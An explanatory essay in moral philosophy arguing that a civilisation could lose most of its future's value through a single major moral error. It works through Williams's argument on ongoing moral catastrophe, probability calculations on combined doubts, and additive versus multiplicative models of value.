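# How getting one major moral question wrong could cost the future most of its value

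## What the argument says and how it measures value

According to a recent line of argument in moral philosophy, a civilisation could survive, grow rich and please nearly everyone who lives in it, and still lose most of the value its future might have had by answering one major moral question wrongly. The argument extends to the long-term future the kind of dispute people already have about abortion, what humans owe to animals and wild nature, how much the rich must do for the poor, and whether there is a god whose commands they should obey. In each of these disputes, at least one side believes that the other is defending something terrible.

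Today's world gives a first idea of how one major moral mistake could deprive the future of most of its value. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how narrow the range of very good futures is, describes how the world looks today from six moral perspectives.

| Moral perspective | What it counts as today's catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Most religious views | The greater part of humanity follows the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are wearing away. |
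| Conservative morality | Most people break norms of sexual propriety, marriage and birth rates are falling in most countries, and gambling and drug use are common. |
| Pro-life ethics | Over 70 million abortions take place each year, more than 100 for every homicide. |
| Cosmopolitan ethics | Millions of children die each year of diseases that are easy to prevent, and limits on immigration restrict people's freedom and keep the world poorer. |
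| Environmentalism | Humans are changing the climate, destroying ecosystems and driving species to extinction. |
| Communism and various forms of socialism | Capitalism prevails, with extreme inequality and widespread alienation among workers. |

Each row means only that, on one moral view, the present is deeply flawed, so that modern society has lost a significant fraction of the value it could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not mean that, on these views, a world that stayed as it is would be worse than extinction, or that the world has got worse over time. No row covers the industrial farming of tens of billions of animals a year, which they call a catastrophe in their own voice. On most older moral views, the present would be even worse. The notes to *No Easy Eutopia*, in the copy that its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, posted on a discussion forum, mention societies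 that would be aghast at the modern loss of honour, loyalty and warrior virtues, and people who cared above all that their own religion, nation or empire should dominate the others.

The table is weaker evidence than it may look. It records six verdicts without showing that any is correct, and Moorhouse and MacAskill picked the six as illustrations. People also tend to name and follow moral views that object to something, so a list of well-known views will read as a list of complaints however good or bad the world is. The table does show that no policy could satisfy everyone on it. The religious row alone contains rival faiths, and a world that converted to one of them would look worse to believers in the rest.

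### The argument in four steps

1. Many moral questions with large consequences remain in dispute.
2. A civilisation has to act on some answer to each of them, and it will probably act on a wrong answer to at least one.
3. A wrong answer to a single question could remove most of the value of the future, even if the civilisation answers all the others correctly.
4. So a future that keeps most of its possible value is hard to secure, and survival and prosperity do not guarantee it.

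Few people would deny that these moral disputes exist. The chance of getting at least one question wrong depends on how many there are and how confident one can be about each. Whether one error could be ruinous depends on how the good things in a future combine. They may simply add up, so that losing one leaves the others intact, or they may depend on one another, so that losing one spoils the rest.

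The argument requires the likely errors to be the ruinous ones. It is not enough that error is likely and that some errors are ruinous, because civilisations might tend to err on minor questions and get the most important ones right. The errors must also last. Slavery persisted for thousands of years before most societies abolished it, but even a wrong that lasts that long might affect only a small part of a history that runs for millions of years. For one error to remove most of the future's value, something has to keep it in place. This could be lock-in, a decision or event that fixes values or institutions so that later people cannot change them, or the error could persist because nobody notices it.

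The conclusion that a very good future is "hard to secure" means only that very few of the futures into which a civilisation might drift are very good. It leaves open how likely a civilisation is to steer towards one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A drifting ship will probably miss a small and distant island, but a ship with good navigation may find it, and the expedition can succeed even if only some of the crew get there, in smaller boats. The four steps concern the size of the island. Good navigation stands for convergence, in which different people come to hold the same moral view after reflection, and, one hopes, the correct one. The smaller boats stand for a minority who hold the correct view and bargain with everyone else.

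### A scale built from gambles

Saying that an error removes "most" of a future's value requires a way to measure value. Moral views disagree about how much wealth and population matter, so neither can serve as the measure. Moorhouse and MacAskill adapt a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised for measuring a person's preferences, applying it to a moral ranking of outcomes. The method requires only comparisons between certain outcomes and gambles.

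The scale sets extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, so the chance of a better one is one in ten thousand.

Now take some other future, X, and compare X for certain with a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the gamble is better than X, then X is worth less than 0.5, and a best feasible future is more than twice as good as X. To find the exact value of X, one varies the odds until neither option is better than the other:

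v(X) = p when X for certain is exactly as good as a probability p of a best feasible future and a probability 1 − p of extinction.

A future exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is therefore worth 0.1. The same method can assign negative values. Suppose that certain extinction, which has value 0, is exactly as good as a gamble with probability q of a best feasible future and probability 1 − q of some terrible future Y. Then q + (1 − q) × v(Y) = 0, which gives v(Y) = −q/(1 − q). Y is worth −1 if a 50% chance of a best feasible future is just enough to offset the risk of Y, and −9 if it takes a 90% chance.

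Two thresholds divide the upper part of the scale. A mostly-great future has at least half the value of a best feasible future, and a eutopia has at least 90% of it. (The "eu" in "eutopia" comes from the Greek for "good" or "well", and unlike "utopia" the word does not imply perfection.) Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, though only the second makes a future mostly great.

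A future whose chance is far below one in ten thousand does not set the benchmark, however wonderful it would be, so a civilisation loses nothing on this scale by missing it. In Forethought's notes, these probabilities are the ones an imagined observer would assign if they were much better informed than anyone today but still could not predict chaotic processes. Each moral view ranks futures differently, so each has its own best feasible future. An environmentalist and a socialist will give the value 1 to different futures, and the scale does not settle whether those two 1s matter equally.

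The method works only for moral views that meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, at the same odds, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

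Many views satisfy all four conditions, including views on which right action involves more than producing good results. But a view on which some goods are incomparable violates completeness, and a religious view that promises an infinite reward violates continuity, so the scale may not fit every perspective in the table.

Because gambles define the scale, it has some strange implications. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, one should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that would be wonderful in absolute terms. A eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than any future worth less than 0.5. Most people will probably recoil from the gamble. The scale doesn't account for dislike of risk separately, so their reaction counts as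 a judgement that the safe future is worth more than the gamble. Anyone who still recoils after careful thought has some reason to doubt that wonderful-looking futures lose most of the possible value.

However, hoping for a gamble is different from choosing it. According to Forethought's notes, someone can rank the gamble higher and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. MacAskill (2025) likewise says in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, that his case does not require consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends wholly on the value of its outcomes.

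MacAskill uses the scale to compare reducing the risk of catastrophe with improving the future humanity will have if it survives. On figures he says are close to his own views, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and the future will be worth 0.1 if it does. Removing every risk to survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising the value of the surviving future from 0.1 to 1, with the risks unchanged, would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. The inputs are rough, and MacAskill thinks improving the surviving future is probably less tractable, but the comparison explains why the size of the loss from moral error matters so much to him.

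### Good, nearly worthless and negative futures

A future can "lose most of its value" and end up in any of three very different conditions.

If the best feasible future is worth 1, a future worth 0.1 has lost 90% of the possible value but could still be splendid. MacAskill suggests that moving from today's world to a common-sense utopia, a rich and free society without our most glaring flaws, might be a very small gain compared with moving from that utopia to the best feasible futures. The extinction of such a utopia would still be a great loss.

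A future with a score near zero may be worth almost nothing. Examples are a lifeless universe and, if feeling is what matters, a universe full of machines that feel nothing. But a good future can also score low if the best possible future is vastly better. In one example, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that a view on which value has no upper limit gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001, even though a hundred billion happy people live in it. The low score doesn't make their lives any less happy, and this future is still better than extinction.

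The future may also be negative, meaning below 0 on the scale and worse than extinction. This is a much stronger criticism than any in the table of six perspectives, where the world only falls far short. MacAskill's series also concentrates on making good futures better, though he accepts that avoiding negative ones might be the top priority on some values.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle tells impartial altruists to concentrate on reducing existential risk. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that the principle makes most sense if nearly all likely futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, so that the middle of the scale hardly matters, and they reject that assumption. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the essay, they argue that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked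 in during the coming century, and that people could influence which ones do. If they are right, one has to ask both whether a civilisation has made a moral error and how far down the scale the error has taken it.

### Moral error and contented societies

A moral error occurs when a society loses a great deal of value by acting on a mistaken moral view that most of its members endorse. A tyranny that most people hate is not a moral error, even if it ruins the future. Nor is it a moral error when decision-makers know what is right but ignore it out of self-interest, or hold sound moral views but get the facts wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss these failures alongside mistaken moral belief, and in practice the two overlap because people readily believe what suits them.

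A society in moral error may be perfectly content, because its members have the world they want but want the wrong things. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that in past societies that practised slavery or subjugated women, the wrong was often far from obvious at the time, even to the victims. A technically advanced society could go further and engineer its members' preferences, and those of their children, to fit mediocre circumstances. Contentment is therefore poor evidence that a society has got its morals right, and a contented society has little reason to look for its mistake. One could reply that if all that matters is that people get what they want, a contented society cannot be far wrong, unless it ignores the wants of animals or others who lose out. Whether one finds it plausible that a contented society could be a catastrophe depends a good deal on whether one accepts that view.

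MacAskill holds that the word "mistaken" need not presuppose objective moral facts. Someone who denies that there are such facts can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection, and can still worry that the future will go against those preferences. On this reading, however, two people whose preferences would differ even after ideal reflection can disagree about whether the same society is in moral error without either being wrong.

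The philosopher Evan Williams also uses the objective reading, but he applies it to a related idea, moral catastrophe. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) defines this as wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many people. Serious wrongs are closer to death or slavery than to insult. A single wrongful execution is too small in scale to qualify. Those responsible can include people who took part only indirectly, such as Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced. Moral error concerns lost value instead of wrongdoing, so a society can commit one without the other. If it oppresses millions for a century and then stops, it has committed a moral catastrophe but may have lost little of the value of a very long future. It may also lose nearly all of that value without wronging anybody, by settling for a small part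 of what it could have achieved.

### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in 2009 that the loss of a single component of human values could leave the future worthless. Williams came to the subject from applied ethics, and argued that our society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it, because past societies did and because there are so many possible mistakes. MacAskill later posted an unfinished draft on moral error online, apparently for a debate week in March 2025. Tremlett (2025) announced a written discussion for that week in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. The *Better Futures* series followed in August 2025. Moorhouse and MacAskill wrote two of its essays together. *No Easy Eutopia*, which cites Williams, is about how few possible futures are close to the best,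 and *Convergence and Compromise* is about whether people would reach one of them anyway.

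## How small doubts about many questions add up

The second of the argument's four steps is that a civilisation will probably act on a wrong answer to at least one major moral question. Williams similarly argues that liberal Western societies today, and the United States in particular, are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it, though he does not say which of their practices it is.

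His three conditions (serious wrongdoing, on a large scale, with responsibility spread through society) are broad. On his account, responsibility for Nazi crimes extends to Germans who backed the regime for its economic policy or out of patriotism, and to anyone who did less to oppose it than they should have. Linch (2019), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, an online outline of the paper, notes that the third condition excludes a crime that a dictator commits alone and that nobody else could have prevented.

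For Williams, a catastrophe can come from either bad values or false beliefs about the facts. One person might have supported the murder of Jews as a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and another because he believed in a Jewish conspiracy. In Williams's view, both took part in the same catastrophe. The risk he describes therefore includes factual error as well as moral error.

### The argument from history

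Almost every past society did grave wrong, and many of the people responsible thought well of themselves. Williams mentions crusaders and inquisitors who killed and tortured for a God they called good, soldiers proud of bringing "civilization" to conquered peoples, and men who stoned their wives or daughters to death in the name of honour. Some were surely cynics, but he finds it hard to believe that so many were only pretending. He concludes that people can have enormous moral blind spots, and that we probably have some too.

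Williams's best example is the Romans, who congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. They had made real progress but could not see how much remained. Williams thinks we are in much the same position. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

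Williams says he is no historian and his view of how sincere past wrongdoers were is largely an impression. The practices themselves are not in doubt. *Moral progress*, a review of recent research, notes that two hundred years ago millions of Chinese girls had bound feet, the American economy thrived on slavery, and people ridiculed the idea of treating animals humanely. A blog post defending Williams says that no record from the first several thousand years of civilisation shows anyone proposing to abolish slavery.

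The inference from past to present is easier to attack. *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), a long reply to Williams on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, agrees that it is the more vulnerable part of the argument but still accepts it, on the ground that only arrogance could lead us to think our moral knowledge complete. This seems a little hasty, since a society can have incomplete moral knowledge without committing anything as bad as slavery. Most people now also see moral improvement in the historical record, so perhaps the remaining errors are smaller than the ones we have corrected. The point about parents and children supports only the conclusion that we have not got everything right. But segregation is recent, and it would be surprising if the last great wrong had ended just before our time.

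Moral conservatives might reject an earlier step in the argument, because they prefer some of the older values it treats as blind spots. But they would then have to say that abandoning those values was a mistake, so they may reach Williams's conclusion for a different reason. History gives good reason to take seriously the possibility of a present catastrophe, though it doesn't establish how likely one is.

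### Seven kinds of mistake

Williams's other argument does not depend on the past. He asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes triumph and that society becomes exactly as they think best. Even then, he argues, a catastrophe would probably be under way, because there are so many ways to fail. He describes seven kinds of mistake, and a society could avoid several of them and still make another:

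1. Moral standing: it could be wrong about whose interests count, for example those of foetuses or animals.
2. Harm: it could know who counts but be wrong about what is good for them. Richard Dawkins, for instance, has suggested that religious indoctrination can damage children badly enough to qualify as abuse.
3. Other duties: it could understand harm but underrate a duty such as keeping promises. Over 800,000 American couples a year divorce after solemnly promising to stay together until death.
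4. Fairness: it could misjudge how to weigh one person's claims against another's, or against freedom. Disputes about affirmative action and taxation are of this kind.
5. Responses to injustice: it could know what is just but go wrong in preventing or punishing injustice. At least one and a half million American prisoners would be free if the United States had an incarceration rate as low as those of Britain, Canada or Mexico.
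6. Responsibility: it could wrongly think itself entitled to ignore a bad situation, such as that of the more than a billion people who live in desperate poverty or under terrible oppression.
7. The future: it could misjudge what it owes to later generations, or how best to provide for them. Present choices might decide whether humanity dies out within a few centuries or spreads across the stars for millions of years.

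The figures are those Williams gave in 2015, and he thinks the list is far from exhaustive. It also omits questions that nobody has raised yet. In a footnote, he imagines that the nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain let a dominant consciousness in one half give orders to a subordinate one in the other, rather than uniting them in a single mind. If so, the United States would contain some 300 million slaves that nobody had noticed. He offers this as a worst case that most readers will never have considered.

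Many of these questions allow a catastrophic error in either direction. A country may punish criminals more harshly than they deserve, or more leniently than their victims deserve. It may fight too many foreign wars and kill people without justification, or fight too few and leave oppressed people under tyrants. If it gives foetuses too little moral weight, it permits grave wrongs against them, and if it gives them too much, it imposes heavy burdens on women for no good reason. A country can't avoid these risks by doing nothing, because some of the possible errors are failures to help. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that a future civilisation would often have no option that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

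The less room there is between the two errors, the more this adds to the danger. Williams compares a society's course to the strait between Scylla and Charybdis, the two monsters of Greek myth, where a ship that avoided one came within reach of the other. The comparison fits abortion better than taxation, because tax rates can vary a good deal before they become a catastrophe in either direction, but there is much less middle ground on whether a foetus has the same right to life as an adult.

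### Fifteen doubts of 5%

To show how the risks combine, Williams supposes that we are 95% confident in each of 15 propositions: that legal abortion is not morally catastrophic, that the high incarceration rate is not, that world poverty is not, and so on. He also supposes that the possible errors are independent, so that learning of one would not change the probability of any other. The probability that all 15 propositions are true is then

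0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

which leaves a probability of 0.54 that at least one is false. Someone could be confident in each policy taken separately and still think it more likely than not that one of them is a catastrophe.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. At 99% confidence in each of the 15 propositions, the chance of at least one error is only 14%, and at 90% it is 79%. The chance exceeds one half with 14 independent questions when each doubt is 5%, and with 69 when each doubt is 1%. Williams considers his figures very conservative, because he thinks a full list would have far more than 15 entries and some of the doubts should be much larger than 5%.

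Linch notes that this calculation assumes the errors are independent. Without that assumption, we know only that the chance of at least one error is between the chance of the most likely single error and the sum of all the chances. For 15 questions with a 5% chance of error each, that range is 5% to 75%.

| How the 15 possible errors are related | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors, if there are any |
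|---|---|---|
| They coincide completely, so a society makes all of them or none | 5% | 15 |
| They partly share a cause | 41% | 1.8 |
| They are independent | 54% | 1.4 |
| They are mutually exclusive, so a society can make only one | 75% | 1 |

The row with a partly shared cause is based on a one-in-ten chance that something is badly wrong with the way a society forms its moral views. If so, each of the society's 15 answers has a 25% chance of being catastrophically wrong. Otherwise, the chance is about 2.8% for each. Overall, each answer still has a 5% chance of being catastrophically wrong, but the chance of at least one such error falls to 41%.

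Williams points out that many of the possible errors exclude one another, such as being too harsh and being too lenient, and he argues that the true chance of at least one error is therefore higher than calculated. This does raise the chance, but only slightly. Two independent errors with a 5% chance each give a 9.75% chance of at least one, while two mutually exclusive errors give 10%. If 14 of the 15 errors formed seven such pairs, and everything else stayed independent, the total would rise from 53.7% to 54.6%. Errors that tend to occur together can lower the total by much more than this.

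We have several reasons to expect moral errors to occur together. Some errors may share a premise. If a strict traditional religion is correct, a modern secular society is probably wrong about divorce, abortion and sexual morality. Others may share a psychological cause. The blog post in defence of Williams claims that most past atrocities happened because people's moral circle was too small, so they ignored the interests of those outside their own group. If that is true, a society that neglects animals may well neglect foreigners and future generations too, and a society that overcomes this fault may avoid several catastrophes. This supports the argument from history, because it suggests that the same fault could still be causing errors, but it counts against treating those errors as independent. Philosophical Disquisitions also raises the possibility that we are systematically biased towards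 certain kinds of moral error, but concedes that we would need some confidence in our moral views to identify the bias.

The chance of at least one error also depends on how we count the questions. Doubts about how we treat pigs, chickens and fish are hardly three separate risks, even if they are listed as three questions. Suppose the 15 doubts fall into five independent bundles of three, and the errors within a bundle always occur together. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

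The claim that a catastrophe is more likely than not therefore depends heavily on the errors being independent, at least when the doubts are as small as 5%. It is much safer to claim that the combined risk is greater than the largest single doubt, which is true unless every other error would occur only alongside that one. However the errors are related, the combined risk can't be smaller than the largest doubt. Anyone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the treatment of farm animals is a catastrophe should put the risk of some catastrophe at 30% or more. One or two serious doubts like this may matter more than a long list of small ones.

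The expected number of errors is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 in every row of the table, whatever the dependence between errors. If each error did the same damage regardless of the others, the expected damage would also be the same in every row. Dependence matters when a single error is enough to ruin the future. Further errors then add little harm, so it is better for errors to occur together, because a civilisation whose errors coincide completely has a 95% chance of making none.

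### Whether there has to be a moral truth

Williams thinks that one can escape this reasoning only by finding a systematic reason why moral catastrophes are impossible. His example is moral non-realism, the view that there are no objective moral facts, which would rule out all the disaster scenarios because there would be nothing to be wrong about. He addresses the paper to fellow realists and rejects non-realism because he cannot believe that a sincere Nazi, acting on his own values and those of his society, made no moral mistake. A reader who commented on a post about Williams disagreed. The reader accepted that people in a hundred years may judge that our society committed moral catastrophes, but said "there's no one true reference frame" from which to judge.

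Suspecting that there are no moral facts lowers this risk but does not remove it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that non-realism is true, and that no catastrophe is possible if it is. If they still have 15 independent doubts of 5% each in the case where realism is true, their overall chance of at least one error is 0.8 × 54%, or about 43%.

MacAskill judges whether a view is "mistaken" by what a person would prefer after ideal reflection, so the worry applies even to a convinced non-realist. For each of 15 practices, they can ask how confident they are that they would not see it as a catastrophe after reflecting long and well enough. If they are 95% confident each time, the calculation is the same as before. They can also condemn the sincere Nazi by their own reflective standard.

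The argument from history is weaker on this reading, because the fact that the Romans fall short of our standards is no evidence that we fall short of our own. The argument would need evidence that the Romans would have rejected slavery by their own standards if they had thought about it for longer. Nobody can observe ideal reflection, although many people raised in slave-owning societies did come to oppose slavery. Non-realists can at least agree that there has been moral progress. *What Do We Have to Lose?*, a paper on technology and moral struggle, uses an account by the philosopher Dale Jamieson that realists and non-realists can both accept, and that counts the abolition of slavery and the reduction of poverty as progress.

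Williams considers one other way out, the view that innocent mistakes are always excused. On this view, a society does no wrong when it fails in a duty it could not have discovered from the information it had. He disagrees, but the dispute hardly matters for the value of the future, because an excusable mistake can harm its victims just as much as a culpable one.

### A million victims a year

Each possible mistake on Williams's list would seriously victimise about a million people a year, or do something comparably bad. He notes that this is roughly the number of Jews the Nazis killed per year during the Holocaust. That is a high threshold for wrongdoing, but a wrong can meet it without making the world lose most of its value.

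About 130 million people are born each year. If a catastrophe removed all the value from a million of those lives each year and affected nobody else, the loss would be less than 1% of the total on a moral view that simply adds up how well people's lives go. To remove half the value, it would have to do this to about 65 million lives a year. The loss could be greater if the victims suffered so much that their lives had negative value, or if injustice made the world worse beyond the harm to its victims. Still, a person can consistently call a practice monstrous and think that the world keeps nearly all of its value.

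Some of the mistakes on the list could far exceed the threshold. Neglect of the global poor involves more than a billion people, and a mistake about future generations could affect almost everything still to come. But the 5% doubts in the calculation are about grave wrongdoing, and they can't be used as the chance of losing most of the future's value. Someone might think there is a 5% chance that mass imprisonment is a moral catastrophe, but almost no chance that it will make the future lose half of its value.

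Moorhouse and MacAskill list 13 areas in which a future civilisation could go badly wrong, from its treatment of digital minds to how quickly it uses up its resources, and they expect the list to be very far from complete. If each area carried an independent 1% chance of an error that removed most of the future's value, the chance of at least one such error would be 12%. At 5% it would be 49%, and at 20% about 95%. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not assign these probabilities, and reasonable figures would depend on how a single flaw could do so much damage to an otherwise good future.

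## How one error could remove most of the value

A single flaw could remove most of the value of an otherwise great future if that value comes from multiplying several factors together rather than adding them. Moorhouse and MacAskill propose a model of this kind, with fairly independent factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A civilisation of happy, free clones falls far short of the ideal on this model because it scores very badly on diversity. A civilisation of happy and very varied drones, engineered to be content, also falls far short because it scores very badly on freedom.

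### Adding and multiplying

Suppose each of five factors has a score between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best), and a future scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth. If value is a sum in which every factor has the same weight, it equals the average score:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74.

If value is the product, it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066.

If the fifth factor had also scored 0.9, the average would have been 0.9 and the product 0.59. The one failure therefore removes 18% of the value if value is the average of the factors and 89% if it is their product. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar example with six factors scoring 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78 and the product is 0.021.

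For a given average, the product is also higher when the scores are more even. A future that scores 0.74 on all five factors has the same average as the one above, but its product is 0.22, more than three times as high. If value is the product, it also matters which factor a civilisation improves. Raising the failing factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth, even though both changes raise the average by the same amount.

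### Five factors drawn at random

To see how rare very good futures might be, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine giving each factor an independent random score, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each factor's mean score is 0.5, so the mean product of N factors is 0.5^N. For five factors, the mean is about 0.03, the median is only 0.009, the 75th percentile is 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is 0.48. The mean is almost as high as the 75th percentile because a few very good futures pull it up.

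Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this example, but their own definition uses the 99.99th. The chance that the product of five such factors is at least x is

P(x) = 1 − x(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln x.

P(x) is one in ten thousand when x is about 0.64, so that is the score of a best feasible future. A mostly-great future needs half of this, or 0.32, and P(0.32) is about 0.6%, so about one future in 160 is mostly great. About 0.03% are eutopias. On the value scale, where a best feasible future is worth 1, the mean future is worth 0.05 and the median future 0.015.

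In this model, a future can't be mostly great if it scores below 0.32 on any of the five factors, even if it is perfect on the other four. A future that scores equally on all five needs about 0.8 on each. If value were instead the average of the same five random scores, the 99.99th percentile would be 0.92 and 62% of futures would reach half of that, making mostly-great futures about a hundred times more common than when the scores are multiplied.

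The 0.6% figure assumes that the factors are independent. If a future instead has the same score u on every factor, the product is u⁵. The best feasible future then scores almost exactly 1, and a mostly-great future needs u to be at least 0.87, which happens 13% of the time.

| How the five factors vary | Best feasible product | Mostly-great futures if value is the product | Mostly-great futures if value is the average |
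|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently of the others | 0.64 | 0.6% | 62% |
| In two independent groups, of three and two factors, with equal scores within each group | 0.97 | 3.6% | 51% |
| All together | 1.00 | 13% | 50% |

When factors move together, high scores occur alongside other high scores, so fewer of them are multiplied by a low one. The mean product rises from 0.03 to 0.17, while the mean of the average score is 0.5 in every row. Even when all five factors move together, 87% of futures are not mostly great.

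We have some reason to expect real factors to share causes, since a tyranny could damage several at once and careful moral reflection might improve several. But factors can also compete. A society that wants more diversity may have to accept less equality, and resources used for one good are unavailable for another. If high scores on some factors tend to come with low scores on others, mostly-great futures could be even rarer than 0.6%.

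Moorhouse and MacAskill call their example a toy model, and nobody knows how the scores of real futures would vary, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The example shows how much follows if value multiplies, but we still need a reason to think it does.

### Why value might multiply

The clearest case is total utilitarianism, the view that the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing in it. That sum equals the future's size (the number of lives) multiplied by its quality (the average wellbeing per life). A civilisation that fills galaxies with beings that feel nothing therefore has a value of zero.

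Total utilitarianism adds up the value of different lives, so an error that ruins a small share of them usually removes only a small share of the total. An error scales down the whole total only if it affects nearly every life, for example because the civilisation has a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* describes an error of this pervasive kind. He asks readers to imagine a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. If such a mind controlled the future, it would replay a single superb experience everywhere it could reach, until the end of time. Even if no experience could be more enjoyable, Yudkowsky thinks this future would be worth almost nothing.

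Yudkowsky describes two other minds that each lack one component of human value. The first wants to feel that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and does not care whether it has done any of these things. The second makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He is unsure whether this second mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one component whose loss would destroy all the value, but not that this is true of every component.

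The boredom example also suggests how a factor could fall almost to zero. A powerful agent that gives no weight to variety has a reason to eliminate it, because by its own standards any time spent on the second-best experience is wasted. But Yudkowsky is writing mainly about artificial minds whose goals do not come from human morality. A human society with mistaken views about variety would probably still have a good deal of it, since its members would get bored. Someone who thinks only the quality of experience matters may also dispute his verdict and see little wrong with repeating the best experience forever.

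The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a more general reason to doubt that values add up. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. This is his principle of organic unities. In his example, a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and being aware of something is not always worth much either. Yet Moore thinks that being aware of a beautiful object has great value, far more than the sum of the two parts.

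The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* writes the value of a whole as a + b + c, where a and b are the values of the parts on their own and c is the extra value of having them together in the right relation. Suppose that awareness of a beautiful object is worth 1, the object is worth 0 and c is 9, so the whole is worth 10. If the object disappears and the awareness remains, only 1 is left, so losing a part with no value of its own has removed 90% of the total. One missing part can therefore remove most of the value even if value is not strictly a product.

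Moore also allowed that pleasure might work much more like a factor in a product. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had argued that a world without pleasure would contain nothing good, and that pleasure must therefore be the only ultimate good. Moore replied that this does not follow. Perhaps nothing has value without some pleasure, but once there is some, love or the awareness of beauty makes the whole better. Similarly, a product is zero if any one factor is zero, but otherwise the other factors still matter a great deal.

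We can't infer from Moore's principle how often this happens, though. The extra value c may be tiny or negative. Adding something bad can even improve the whole. Moore thought that vice and suffering are both bad, but that punishing a vicious person can make the situation better overall. Many philosophers consider the principle fundamental to ethics, but the paper *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it.

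Some familiar examples of organic unities are about usefulness instead of value for its own sake. *The Significance of Value Additivity* mentions a knife and fork, which are much more useful together than apart, and a well-coordinated football team of mediocre players that beats a team of brilliant individualists. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to personal wealth, which is distributed roughly as one would expect if many contributing factors multiply. Among people who care mainly about wealth, those who do well on every factor can end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. These examples show that causes can multiply to produce a result, but they give little support to the claim that happiness and freedom multiply in moral value.

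Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison with individual lives is more relevant. They ask readers to think of someone whose life goes well except for one problem, such as chronic pain, severe depression or anxiety. Without that problem, this person would have one of the best lives anyone lives today, but it may leave their overall wellbeing much closer to that of a typical person.

This seems plausible, but addition could explain it as well as multiplication. Chronic pain can disrupt sleep, work and friendships, and those losses could add up. A better test is to imagine that the pain leaves everything else unchanged, and ask whether the person's friendships are then worth less. Pain may also be so bad in itself that it outweighs many other goods, which again requires only addition. And a typical life is still well worth living, so the comparison better supports the claim that one problem can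 remove much of a life's value than the claim that it can remove almost all of it.

### Whether other goods can compensate

Many people will think that a future with too little diversity could make up for it with more happiness. On an additive view, the total goodness of a thing is the sum of the goodness of its features, so this is always possible in principle. Schwarz defends the additive view in *Is value additive?*, though he notes that it seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. Heathwood (2013) observes in *Organic Unities* that a life consists of its days, so the simplest answer is that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days.

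Even when value is additive, one error can remove most of it if one feature matters much more than all the others together. Suppose value is a weighted average of five scores, each 0.9, and freedom has 80% of the weight. If freedom falls to 0.1, the future loses 71% of its value. People who think one moral question matters far more than the rest therefore do not need the product model, but they would have to defend giving that question such a large weight.

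When factors are multiplied, a high value on one can still make up for a low value on another. On total utilitarianism, a future with a tenth of the average wellbeing can be just as good if it has ten times as many people. Compensation fails in the toy model because the factors are multiplied and none can exceed 1, so four perfect scores can't make up for a score of 0.1 on the fifth.

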